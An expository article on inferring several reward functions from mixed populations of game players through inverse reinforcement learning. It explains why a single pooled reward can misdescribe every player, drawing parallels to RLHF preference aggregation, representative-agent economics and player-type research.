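# Inferring several reward functions from a mixed population of players

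## How a reward is inferred from play

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a set of machine-learning methods for inferring what someone wants from what they do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action, and trains a program by trial and error to collect a high total score. In IRL, the researcher starts with a record of behaviour and looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense.

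Games suit this kind of study because they produce detailed records. Suppose one player of an online role-playing game enters every cave and kills whatever lives there, while another walks past the caves to uncover blank parts of the map. The game logs both players' positions, actions and times, but not their motives. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) used a real log of this kind, which covered more than 70,000 World of Warcraft users at ten-minute intervals over three years. They computed five quantities that a player might care about, including how fast the player levelled up, visits to arenas for fighting other players, and time spent in the current guild (a standing group of players). They then estimated how much weight players put on each.

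### Why look for the reward

The obvious alternative is to train a classifier to predict a player's next action from the current situation. That may be enough for a game that never changes, but studios do change their games. If designers put a river in front of the caves, knowing what players did at the old entrance is little help, whereas someone who knows that a player likes fighting can work out that the player will look for a bridge. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this argument to the economist Robert Lucas's critique of forecasting, which holds that decision rules change with circumstances, so a forecaster needs to know the preferences behind them. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a similar example from robotics. A simulated four-legged "ant" trained by imitation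 failed completely once the experimenters disabled two of its legs, while an ant trained on a recovered reward developed a new crawling gait.

A reward is also compact enough for a designer to read when it consists of five weights, whereas a policy covering thousands of situations is hardly readable. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) cites compactness, transfer and readability as reasons to recover rewards. Studios already collect play from test sessions and live players, and they want computer-controlled characters that behave like people, as *TROFI* (2025) describes. A reward can also guide an agent that serves the player. In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) define the learner's task as performing well under the expert's reward, which need not mean repeating the expert's moves. For example, a companion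 character that has inferred that the player likes exploring could scout ahead, even if the player never did.

The evidence that a reward-based model predicts play better than one that copies players is weaker than the argument for it. In the World of Warcraft study, the reward-based model correctly predicted 56.5% of players' next moves between zones, against 31.0% for a classifier that copied players' moves. But the reward-based model used a deep neural network and the classifier did not. When Wang and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, accuracy fell to 29.5%, so the network may account for much of the gap.

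### A game as a decision process

To infer a reward one first needs a model of how rewards produce play. The standard one is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- a set of states s, such as the player's position, health and the explored part of the map;
- a set of actions a;
- a transition rule T(s′|s,a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
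- a reward function r(s,a).

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In IRL, the first four parts are usually given or estimated from the log, and r is unknown.

A trajectory τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …) is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one stretch of play. To keep the search for r manageable, researchers commonly describe each state and action by a few features φ(s,a) and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

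r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) = θ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s,a)

In the cave example, φ₁ might be 1 when the player attacks and 0 otherwise, and φ₂ might be 1 when the player uncovers new ground. The reward weights θ₁ and θ₂ express how much the player values each. The feature counts f(τ) of a trajectory τ are the discounted sums of the features along it, and the trajectory's total reward is θ·f(τ).

A perfectly consistent player would always take the action with the highest expected total. Real players waver and make mistakes, and a model that gives such actions zero probability cannot survive contact with a log. IRL therefore usually assumes a softmax policy, under which better actions are more likely but never certain. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set it out in three linked formulas:

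Q(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) V(s′), summing over next states s′

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,b), summing over the available actions b

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

Here Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then continuing to play, V(s) is the value of being in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. If the game has a last step, one computes all three backwards from it. If fighting and exploring are the only choices and fighting has a Q-value one unit higher, the player fights about 73% of the time. If the gap is three units, the player fights about 95% of the time. Doubling both the player's reward weights and the noise in their choices would leave their behavior unchanged, so the formulas can fix the noise at one unit.

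The logarithm in V affects which rewards fit. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives the example of three equally good routes between two points, two of which share their first step. If the player compares first steps by the best route beyond each, the lone route gets probability one half and the other two get a quarter each, although nothing about the routes justifies the difference. The log-sum formula counts both continuations of the shared step, so each route gets one third.

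### Fitting the weights

Maximum-likelihood IRL picks the weights that make the recorded actions most probable. For N trajectories it maximises

L(θ) = Σᵢ Σ log π(a|s), with the inner sum over each state and action in trajectory τᵢ.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues illustrate this on a five-by-five grid with puddles, a start and a goal, using a slightly different rule for blending future values. From a single path that reaches the goal and avoids the puddles, their method gives the goal the highest reward and puddles a lower one than bare ground. The path was one of many shortest paths, so the walker might have missed the puddles by luck. But the observed path is more probable if the walker avoided them on purpose, so that explanation has the higher likelihood. The inference is uncertain from one path but would be safe from fifty dry ones.

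Maximum-entropy IRL starts from a different principle and arrives at nearly the same place. Many distributions over trajectories have the same average feature counts as the log. Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the greatest entropy, meaning the one that commits itself to nothing beyond those averages. In a game without chance events it has the form

P(τ|θ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ)) over all possible trajectories.

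Each extra unit of total reward makes a trajectory e times, or about 2.7 times, as likely. The central property of the fitted reward follows in three lines. Write f̄ for the average feature counts in the log. The average log-likelihood is

θ·f̄ − log Z(θ).

Differentiating log Z(θ) gives Σ P(τ|θ) f(τ), which is the model's own expected feature count. The slope of the log-likelihood is therefore

f̄ − Σ P(τ|θ) f(τ), that is, observed counts minus expected counts.

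At the maximum, the slope is zero, so the fitted model's averages match those in the log. If the logged sessions average twelve fights and three newly uncovered regions, so do the model's. We can also use the slope to fit the weights. We start with any weights, compute the softmax policy, work out how often it fights and explores, raise the weight of whatever it does less than the players did, and repeat.

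Chance events such as dice rolls and random monsters also add entropy, so maximising the entropy of whole trajectories would favour actions with uncertain outcomes. Maximum causal entropy, which Gleave and Toyer explain, avoids this by counting only the randomness in the player's choices. It yields exactly the softmax policy above, and feature matching still holds.

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, about 13,000 trips before filtering, with 22 features such as road type and turns. On trips held back for testing, the predicted routes shared 78.8% of their distance with the real ones, against 72.4% for a model that took the fastest route. Engineers at Google have since fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and, according to Rawat and Rust, improved route quality by 16–24%. The taxi study fitted one set of weights,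 a collective utility function, to all 25 drivers. Feature matching guarantees that such a model gets the group's averages right, but guarantees nothing about any one driver.

### What behaviour leaves open

Even unlimited play by one perfectly steady player would not determine the reward. If one assumes only that players act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour at all, since every action is then as good as every other. The softmax assumption rules that case out, because a player with nothing to gain would choose at random. A large family of alternatives remains. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and define a new reward:

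r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) Φ(s′)

Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, gives a short proof that r̃ and r produce the same play. Under r̃, every Q(s,a) rises by Φ(s), which is the same for all actions in a state, so their softmax probabilities do not change. This is potential-based shaping, and it accounts for all of the ambiguity in the softmax model when the transitions and discount factor are known. Cao and colleagues confirm the size of this ambiguity by counting. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk unknown numbers but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n numbers free, one for each state.

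In the cave example, a player walks down a long tunnel and fights the monster at the end. The player may enjoy the fight, or may like each step of the tunnel a little and be indifferent to the monster. A suitable potential shifts reward from the end of the tunnel to the steps along it without changing any predicted move. The two explanations lead to different predictions only when the game changes, for instance when a designer removes the monster and keeps the tunnel.

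The usual remedy is to assume that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. It is typically set to zero. In a game, the anchor might be logging out. Since log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s), and the Q-value of a zero-reward anchor consists only of future value, the anchor's observed frequency gives an equation for V with a single solution. The other Q-values and rewards then follow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalizes anchor actions to a broader class of constraints.

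Kang calls an anchor a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it far from innocuous. Both descriptions are fair, because the effect of an anchor depends on where the reward is used. Within the existing game, any anchor fits the play equally well, so the choice makes no difference. In a modified game, a wrong anchor can produce wrong predictions, and predicting play in a modified game was the main reason for wanting a reward. A short list of features also narrows the ambiguity, because few potentials can be written as combinations of two or five features, but the answer then depends on having picked the right features.

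Better data can replace some of these assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behavior under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to a constant. A game update seems to provide two such environments, as long as players want the same things before and after it. That condition can be doubtful, as the World of Warcraft log shows. When an expansion in November 2008 raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, the estimated weight on advancement rose sharply. Players may have come to care more about levels, but it seems at least as likely that veterans at the old maximum, who previously had no levels left to gain, now had ten more.

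### The same model in economics

Economists derived the softmax model in a different way, under the name dynamic discrete choice. The classic application is John Rust's 1987 study of when to replace bus engines, with replacement as the anchor action. In these models, each action has a reward and a private shock that the decision-maker sees but the analyst does not. The decision-maker always takes the action with the highest total, rather than randomising. If the shocks are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like, slightly lopsided curve, the probability that action a has the highest total is given exactly by the softmax formula.

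Kang proves that when the scales of shock and entropy are suitably matched, the two models have the same values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so it is impossible to distinguish them from a log of states and actions. In the IRL model, an odd move is a lapse or deliberate randomness, whereas in the economic model the player had a good reason that is hidden from the analyst. Because the models are equivalent, results on identification and estimation from either field apply in the other.

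### Several rewards, no labels

Everything so far assumed a single θ behind the log. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues dropped that assumption and stated the problem now known as multiple-intention IRL. The log contains N trajectories, τ₁ to τ_N. Behind them lie at most K intentions, with K smaller than N, each a reward function with its own weights θ₁ to θ_K. Each trajectory comes from one intention, and intention k accounts for an unknown share ρₖ of them. No trajectory carries a label. With labels, the problem would split into K ordinary IRL problems. Without them, the probability of the actions in a trajectory is a weighted sum over the possible intentions:

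P(τᵢ) = Σₖ ρₖ Π πₖ(a|s), with the product over each state and action in τᵢ

where πₖ is the softmax policy for θₖ. (The transition probabilities are the same for every intention and drop out of the comparison.) The task is to find the K sets of weights and the K shares that make the whole log most probable, and with them the probability that each trajectory belongs to each intention. These depend on one another, since fitting the weights requires knowing who belongs where and sorting the trajectories requires the weights. Babeş-Vroman and colleagues broke the circle with expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between the two.

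Their formulation lets one person act on different intentions at different times, like a driver who heads calmly for the shops one day and rushes to a meeting the next. When a log identifies its players and their tastes persist, one can instead assign each player to a single type, and the product runs over all of that player's trajectories. Mone and Oliehoek (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work on the version in which K is also unknown. In every version, the shaping ambiguity applies to each of the K rewards separately, so comparing a fighter's reward with an explorer's requires the same anchor for both. If the two types differ in how much they like the anchor action, the comparison will wrongly attribute that difference to the rewards for other actions.

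## Why one reward fitted to many players may describe none of them

Very different groups of players can have the same feature averages, and a single reward fitted to those averages may be far from what any player wants. A small example with three quests shows how this happens.

### Fighters and explorers

Suppose each quest in a game has two features, combat and exploration. The Fight quest has features (1, 0), Explore has (0, 1), and Mixed has (0.6, 0.6). Half the players are fighters with reward weights (4, 0), and half are explorers with weights (0, 4). Each player chooses once and has no future to plan for, so the softmax formula applies directly to the rewards.

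A fighter values the three quests at 4, 0 and 2.4. The exponentials of these values are 54.6, 1 and 11.0, and dividing each by their sum, 66.6, gives the fighter's probability of choosing each quest. The explorer's probabilities are the mirror image.

| Quest | Fighters | Explorers | Everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight (1, 0) | 82.0% | 1.5% | 41.7% |
| Explore (0, 1) | 1.5% | 82.0% | 41.7% |
| Mixed (0.6, 0.6) | 16.5% | 16.5% | 16.5% |

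Now fit one reward to the last column. Fight and Explore are equally popular, so both features must have the same weight w. Fight and Explore are then worth w each and the Mixed quest 1.2w, which makes the Mixed quest exp(0.2w) times as popular as Fight. Therefore

w = log(0.1655 / 0.4173) / 0.2 ≈ −4.6

The pooled reward, a single reward fitted to all players' choices, has weights of about (−4.6, −4.6). It reproduces the three shares exactly, but it implies that players dislike both combat and exploration, and no player does. The Mixed quest contains more combat and exploration in total than either of the others (1.2 against 1), yet few players pick it. Fighters pass it over because it has less combat than Fight, and explorers because it has less exploration than Explore. A reward with equal weights cannot represent either motive, so it can explain Mixed's low share only by implying that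 players want less of both.

The pooled reward fits these shares perfectly, so testing its fit on them would not reveal the mistake, but adding an option would. Suppose players can also do nothing, which has features (0, 0) and therefore a reward of zero. The pooled reward predicts that 98% of players will choose to do nothing, but only 1.5% of either type would. If the designers instead add a lavish quest with features (1, 1), the pooled reward predicts that 0.4% will choose it, but 45% would. Every player prefers the Mixed quest to doing nothing by 2.4 units of reward, but the pooled reward ranks doing nothing higher.

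### The pooled reward and the mean reward

The pooled reward differs from the mean of the players' rewards, which has weights (2, 2) and leads to different conclusions. Under the mean reward, the Mixed quest is worth 2.4 and the other two are worth 2 each, so the best option is one that is nobody's favourite.

The mean reward is useful when the designers can build only one quest and everybody must play it. The Mixed quest gives players 2.4 units on average, compared with 2 for Fight. Averaging makes sense for the same reason when an agent must act for a player whose type it does not know. However, averaging assumes that a unit of reward is worth the same to each player. The softmax model sets the unit by the noise in each player's choices, so a very consistent player counts for more than an erratic one.

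The mean reward is a poor predictor of what players will choose for themselves. It predicts that 43% will choose the Mixed quest, but the true share is 16.5%. Predicting the whole population's choices correctly requires the mixture of policies, in which half the players follow the fighter's softmax policy and half follow the explorer's. Each policy has its own reward, and expectation-maximisation can be used to try to recover both rewards from the log. The table compares the three on several menus, with the true shares taken from the mixture.

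| Menu | Share choosing | Mixture (true) | Pooled reward | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight, Explore, Mixed | Mixed | 16.5% | 16.5% | 42.7% |
| The same plus "do nothing" | Nothing | 1.5% | 97.7% | 3.7% |
| The same three plus a (1, 1) quest | The (1, 1) quest | 45.0% | 0.4% | 67.9% |
| Mixed, "do nothing" | Mixed | 91.7% | 0.4% | 91.7% |
| Fight, Mixed | Fight | 45.8% | 71.6% | 40.1% |

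The mean reward cannot be recovered from anonymous choices either. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that even the ranking of options by mean reward is impossible to learn from such data. Suppose everybody in one population prefers fighting to exploring by 0.34 units, while in another, 80% of players prefer fighting by one unit and 20% prefer exploring by eight. Both populations choose fighting about 58.5% of the time, but the mean reward favours fighting in the first and exploring, by 0.8 units, in the second. A single choice indicates which option a player prefers, but once the preference is strong, it gives hardly any information about how strong.

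### Why a mixture is not a softmax

A mixture of softmax policies is generally not the softmax policy of any single reward in the model. The restriction to rewards in the model matters because any set of non-zero shares on one menu can be reproduced by using the logarithm of each share as that option's reward. In the quest example, the three options gave two ratios to match and the reward had two weights, so the fit was bound to be exact. An exact fit may not be possible when a reward must cover more options than it has weights for, or more than one menu.

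Under a softmax policy, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are their rewards. Adding or removing a third option does not change this ratio, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) notes that the softmax, which economists call the multinomial logit, is the only probabilistic choice model with this property. If a population violates it, no reward in a softmax policy can fit its choices on every menu of options, however many features the researcher adds.

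A mixed population of fighters and explorers violates the independence property when the designers remove Explore. On the full menu, Fight is 2.5 times as popular as the Mixed quest. Any single softmax model must keep that ratio after the removal, so it predicts that 72% of players will choose Fight. The true share is 46%, because most explorers switch to the Mixed quest, and the ratio falls to 0.84. Each fighter and each explorer still obeys the softmax rule. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (2021) shows more generally that a mixture of logits can violate the independence property even when no individual chooser is influenced by the rest of the menu.

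In a game with many states, the mix of players also varies from place to place. If P(k|s) is the probability that a player found in state s belongs to type k, then the log shows the following frequencies in that state:

π(a|s) = Σₖ P(k|s) πₖ(a|s)

Deep in the caves most players are fighters, so the log will contain a lot of fighting there. If a new road then brings explorers through the caves, the frequencies of actions there change even though no player's reward has changed. Anyone who fitted a single reward before the road opened would have attributed the frequent fighting to the caves, when it was due to the players in them.

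### One population, several pooled rewards

Because the mixture breaks the independence property, the pooled reward depends on which options the players had. If the same fighters and explorers are offered the same three quests only two at a time, they split evenly between Fight and Explore. When the Mixed quest is paired with either of the others, 45.8% choose the other quest. One reward again fits all these choices exactly, with weights of about (0.85, 0.85). The players now appear to like fighting and exploring, which they appeared to dislike when they saw all three quests together.

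Adding "do nothing" to the full menu and refitting changes the weights again, to about (1.56, 1.56). This time the fit is imperfect. The reward matches the average amounts of combat and exploration, as it must, but it predicts that 38% of players choose the Mixed quest, when only 16% do. A researcher who compared the predicted shares with the real ones would at least see that something was wrong. The extreme result of −4.6 came from a log whose options were so similar in total content that the unpopularity of the Mixed quest alone determined the sign of the weights. Real logs usually contain more variety, so a complete reversal should be less common than a moderate distortion.

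Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, describe a reversal of this kind in chatbot training, where developers fit a reward to people's choices between answers. In their example, a large majority of annotators prefer GPT-4's informative answers to GPT-3.5's short ones. The fitted reward correctly ranks GPT-4 higher when each question comes with one answer from each system, but it ranks GPT-3.5 higher when there are three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. This happens because the majority splits its votes among three similar answers, while the minority's votes all go to one. A game with one exploration quest and a dozen nearly identical combat quests could produce the same error.

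Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that when choices between pairs are pooled across players and every option has its own free number, the fitted numbers rank the options by Borda count. An option's Borda count is its average probability of winning against the other options. The result follows from feature matching, because with a separate feature for each option, the best fit makes each option's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. The predicted rate rises with the fitted number, so options that win more often receive higher numbers, no matter how much the players who prefer them care.

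In an example by Shirali and colleagues, a third of readers strongly favour long summaries, a third strongly favour short ones, and a third slightly favour medium ones. The mean reward is 1.33 for long and short summaries and 1 for medium ones. But the pooled reward ranks medium summaries, the compromise, first, with a medium summary beating either of the others 50.3% of the time. This is the opposite of what happened with the quests, so pooling does not consistently favour or penalise compromises.

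The same researchers looked for the effect in a Pew Research Center survey, which asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the answers as options and estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and people who named neither party. The mean reward ranked "not at all likely" first. Borda count ranked "not too likely" first, although each group ranked it only second or third. A modest change in how often each answer appeared as the alternative changed the Borda winner. Survey answers are an odd stand-in for choices, but the group differences are real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes more generally that pooled comparisons do not reveal a neutral "human preference", because the resulting score depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed model of choice and the loss function.

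### When pooling does little harm

How much damage pooling does depends on how far apart the types are. Let the two types have weights (2 + d, 2 − d) and (2 − d, 2 + d), so that the mean reward stays at (2, 2) while d controls the distance between them. On the menu of three quests, both pooled weights equal

w = 2 − 5 log cosh d, where cosh d is the average of eᵈ and e⁻ᵈ.

When d is 0.2, both pooled weights are 1.90, close enough to the mean reward for most purposes. When d is 0.5, they fall to 1.40. When d is 1, the types have weights (3, 1) and (1, 3), so every player likes both activities, but both pooled weights are slightly negative, at −0.17. The original fighters and explorers correspond to d = 2.

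Shirali and colleagues give an approximation that applies more widely. For a choice between two options, let Δ be a player's reward for the first minus the reward for the second, and let Δ̄ be its mean across players. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the share of the population choosing the first option is approximately

σ(Δ̄) + ½ σ″(Δ̄) Var(Δ)

The first term is the prediction from the mean reward, and the second corrects for differences between players. For the choice between Fight and doing nothing, Δ is 4 for fighters and 0 for explorers, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 4. The mean reward predicts that 88% will choose Fight, the correction lowers this to 72%, and the true share is 74%. For the choice between the Mixed quest and doing nothing, Δ is 2.4 for everybody, so the mean reward predicts the share exactly. If reward differences vary little between players in all the choices that matter,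 one reward describes the population well, and the pooled and mean rewards are nearly the same.

Large differences can be harmless too, if they have no pattern. Suppose the independent Gumbel shocks of the economists' model are lasting differences between players, so that each player has a private, fixed bonus for every option. Xu and colleagues point out that the population then still follows the softmax formula on every menu, even if each player always makes the same choice from a given menu. One reward then correctly predicts the share of players who choose each option, although it may predict any one player's choices poorly. Fighters and explorers do not fit this description because their tastes are correlated across options, so a player who likes one combat quest will probably like the next.

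Pooling may also be good enough if the studio wants only total shares and does not plan to change the menu. Even the reward with weights of −4.6 is good enough for that. But it would be useless for a companion character that has to serve one player at a time, because it puts a fighter's chance of fighting at 42% when the real figure is 82%.

### The representative individual

Economists have argued for decades about an idea similar to the pooled reward. Many models of a whole economy replace its millions of consumers with one "representative individual", whose choices are supposed to equal the sum of everyone's choices. Kirman (1992) argues in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* that this practice is unjustified and often misleading.

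The combined choices of many sensible people need not look like the choices of any sensible person. A group can choose x when y is available and later choose y when x is available, which a textbook consumer never does. Economists know conditions that rule this out, but they are severe. For one representative consumer to stand in for the group under every distribution of income, everybody must spend an extra pound in the same way at given prices. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2018) require the representative's utility function (the economists' term for a reward function) to belong to the same family as the individuals' own. They show that when each person has a separate allocation x, such a representative exists only if everybody's utility has the form c·x + h(a), with the same c for all. The personal term h(a) does not depend on x and so affects no choice,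 which means these people all have the same preferences.

A representative can exist when everybody shares one outcome, as with a public park, but only if utility separates in a suitable way from the number that distinguishes one person from another. Many standard utility functions fail this condition. For example, if people differ in how much they dislike risk but each has constant relative risk aversion, the average of their utilities has a relative risk aversion that changes with the amount at stake. Rewards that are weighted sums of features do not have this problem, because their average is the reward with the average weights. So the mean reward makes sense for one quest that everybody must play, but fails when players choose their own quests.

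Kirman next objects that a representative who matched the group before a policy change may not match it afterwards, particularly when the change affects only some people. He mentions a study of rules that require investors to put up more of their own money when they buy shares. The new rules affect only some investors, so they change the representative investor, and studying the old one gives the wrong answer. Kirman also criticises the common shortcut of constructing an individual who matches the economy at a single equilibrium and nowhere else. The pooled reward from the three quests is much the same kind of construction, because it matches the players on only one menu.

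The objection most like the reversal in the quest example is about welfare. Even a representative whose choices always match the group's total may prefer situation A to situation B while every actual person prefers B to A. Kirman credits the first numerical example to Michael Jerison in 1984. Jerison (1997), in *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*, calls this Pareto inconsistency and measures how large it can get. It was tiny in the 1984 example, where a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would have brought the representative into agreement with the others. In a newer example, all the consumers need 56% more income than the representative does to compensate for a doubled price.

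That example includes a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises. In a revised version of the paper, Jerison (2006) reports that large inconsistencies require such a good for the representative consumer, and argues that the inconsistencies are probably small in most macroeconomic applications. They remain possible, as Jerison (2023) restates in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer*. Dubé, Joo and Kim, in *Discrete-Choice Models and Representative Consumer Theory*, establish a more favourable result for discrete choices. They show that a broad class of these models has a representative consumer who is valid for judging total welfare when goods are divisible and perfect substitutes. They do not impose Jackson and Yariv's requirement that the representative come from the same family as the individuals.

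The reassuring results are of limited help to someone with a game log. Jerison studies representatives who match total demand at all prices and incomes, and notes that the inconsistencies could only grow if the match were imperfect. A reward fitted to one version of a game meets a much weaker standard. A researcher who fits a softmax reward with the same few features for everybody also requires the representative to come from the same family as the players, a requirement that Jackson and Yariv found very hard to satisfy.

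Kirman also warns that, to reproduce the behaviour of a varied group, a single individual may need very strange characteristics, such as a complicated memory of past income when each real person responds only to the present. And if a single-individual model fits badly, researchers cannot tell from that alone whether the theory of behaviour was wrong or only the assumption that one individual was enough.

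### A test on cola purchases

Hidden types can matter a lot in real data. In one study of cola buyers, leaving them out exaggerated the force of habit. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026) used a panel of grocery purchases by London households from 2015 to 2019. It kept households with more than 10 and fewer than 500 cola-buying trips, which left 75,559 trips. On each trip, a household chose among seven alternatives: regular, diet and zero-sugar versions of Coca-Cola and Pepsi, and everything else. Households chose the same alternative as on their previous trip 70.9% of the time.

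The researchers fitted a dynamic discrete choice model with hidden types. For a household of type m, choosing cola a is worth

γₐᵐ + αᵐ pₐ + ηᵐ (if a was also the last purchase) + a random shock

where γₐᵐ is the type's liking for that cola, pₐ is the price, αᵐ is the type's sensitivity to price, and ηᵐ is a bonus for repeating the last purchase. Households look ahead, with a discount factor of 0.99 for each nine-day interval between purchases, because today's choice affects tomorrow's repeat bonus and prices may change. The researchers split the households into three income groups of roughly 300 to 500 each and estimated the model separately in each group, with anywhere from one to ten hidden types. The estimated responses to price generally settled down at about five types, so they used five as their benchmark.

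Among low-income households, the model with one type implied that a permanent 1% rise in the price of regular Coca-Cola would reduce its share of purchases by 0.91% in the long run. With five types, the figure was 1.93%. For regular Pepsi, it rose from 0.59% to 2.85%. Immediate responses to a temporary price rise changed proportionally more, from 0.13% to 0.80% for regular Pepsi. Across products and income groups, ignoring the hidden types understated these price elasticities by up to about 85%, though the estimate for Diet Coke in the low-income group hardly changed.

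Some households buy Pepsi every time because they like Pepsi, and others buy Coke because they like Coke. The one-type model has a single set of tastes, so it can explain this repeat buying only by raising the repeat bonus, which makes households seem locked into their last purchase and indifferent to price. When the model includes types with different tastes, much of the apparent habit disappears. A game designer faces the same problem with a player who returns to the caves every evening. If the cause is habit, a weekend event that draws the player elsewhere might have a lasting effect, but a player who simply likes caves will be back on Monday. Chen and colleagues could partly distinguish habit from taste because their panel follows the same households through many purchases, which helps reveal differences in taste.

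The researchers then simulated a tax of £0.25 per litre on the two regular colas and calculated the one-time payment that would leave households as well off as before. With five types, the average payment was £5.98 for low-income households, £3.47 for middle-income households and £3.68 for high-income households. These amounts are 10.4, 5.0 and 8.8 times the one-type estimates, so the one-type model underestimated the cost to low-income households by about 90%.

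Most of the cost falls on one type of household in each income group. In the low-income group, households of this type make up 24.5% of the group, would need about £23.20 each, and account for roughly 95% of the total. Households of the other types would need no more than about £1.80 each. The average of £5.98 is therefore close to what hardly any household would need, even though it comes from the better model.

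The exact multiples are somewhat uncertain. Beyond three types, the estimated payments go up and down as the researchers add more types, and the confidence intervals are wide and overlap. The payments also depend on each type's price sensitivity, which is used to convert lost enjoyment into pounds and is estimated imprecisely for some types. Nobody observed the true cost, so the 90% is the difference between two models' estimates. However, the five-type estimates are similar in size to an earlier, separate estimate of about £4.94 for Britain's actual levy on sugary drinks, while the one-type estimates are all below £1.

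## Player types in games research, and rewards for groups known in advance

Games researchers classified players into types long before anyone fitted a reward to a game log. Some asked players what they enjoyed. Others grouped players with similar logs, or built computer-controlled players with hand-written rewards and checked which one a person most resembled. Anyone who wants to infer one reward per type could start from the motives found in questionnaires or the groups found by clustering. The World of Warcraft study fitted rewards to groups known in advance, which requires only ordinary IRL, but it still ran into instructive difficulties.

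### Asking players what they enjoy

*Unsupervised Modelling of Player Style with LDA* (Gow, Baumgarten and colleagues) begins its history of the field with Richard Bartle's work on multi-user dungeons, the text-based ancestors of online role-playing games. Bartle's 1996 essay described four types of player: achievers, who pursue points and levels; explorers, who want to learn how the world works; socialisers, who play for the company; and killers, who enjoy imposing themselves on others. Later authors proposed other sets, such as Bateman and Boon's conquerors, managers, wanderers and participants.

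Nick Yee took a more statistical route. According to Wang and colleagues, Yee's research surveyed 30,000 players of online role-playing games and arrived at ten motivations in three groups:

- achievement: advancement, mechanics and competition;
- social: socialising, relationship and teamwork;
- immersion: discovery, role-playing, customisation and escapism.

Yee used factor analysis to group survey questions whose answers were correlated, and treated each group as measuring one motivation. Each player gets a score on every motivation and can score high on both advancement and teamwork, whereas in Bartle's scheme the same player must be either an achiever or a socialiser.

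Surveys measure what players report about themselves, which is closer to a motive than a count of kills is. But a reward function must specify how much treasure a player would give up to see a new valley, and a high survey score for discovery does not measure that. Players' reports can also differ from how they play. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, cite a study by Green and colleagues in which features of people's play predicted which computer persona they agreed with, but not the style they attributed to themselves. Personality tests have a similar problem. Yannakakis, Spronck and colleagues, in *Player Modeling*, warn that an introverted person may well play like an extrovert.

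### Grouping players by their logs

Researchers can use telemetry, the stream of events that a game sends to its developers, to group players without asking them anything. They turn each player's log into a list of numbers, such as deaths per hour, and look for groups of similar lists. K-means starts with k arbitrary centres, assigns each player to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its players, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Archetypal analysis finds extreme profiles instead of average ones and describes every other player as a blend of them, such as 70% of one and 30% of another.

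One early study, which Gow and colleagues summarise, covered 1,365 complete playthroughs of Tomb Raider: Underworld. It used a self-organising map, a neural network that places similar players near one another, to identify four types of player: Veterans, Solvers, Pacifists and Runners. The map used only six numbers per player, including completion time and causes of death.

Logs vary for many reasons besides the player, and a clustering method may pick up any of them. A stretch of level with snipers will produce different numbers from a stretch without, whoever is playing. Gow and colleagues tried to get around this with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). They asked 32 people to play the first level of Rogue Trooper, a shooter, and recorded the state of the game five times a second. From these logs they took 430 fights that the player survived and described each with 21 features, such as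 the share of time spent moving or in cover. LDA then looked for weighted sums of the features that differ a lot between players and little between fights by the same player. For a set of feature weights a, it maximises

(aᵀ B a) / (aᵀ W a)

where B measures how far the players' averages lie from one another, and W measures how far each player's fights lie from that player's own average.

The researchers compared LDA with principal component analysis, which looks for the directions of greatest variation and ignores who was playing. In the first two principal components, the distance between fights in different parts of the level was 1.30 times the distance between fights in the same part. With LDA the ratio was 1.02, so location hardly mattered. The distance between fights by different players was 1.06 times the distance between fights by the same player with principal components, and 1.47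 times with LDA. Clustering the principal components would therefore have grouped fights by location as much as by player.

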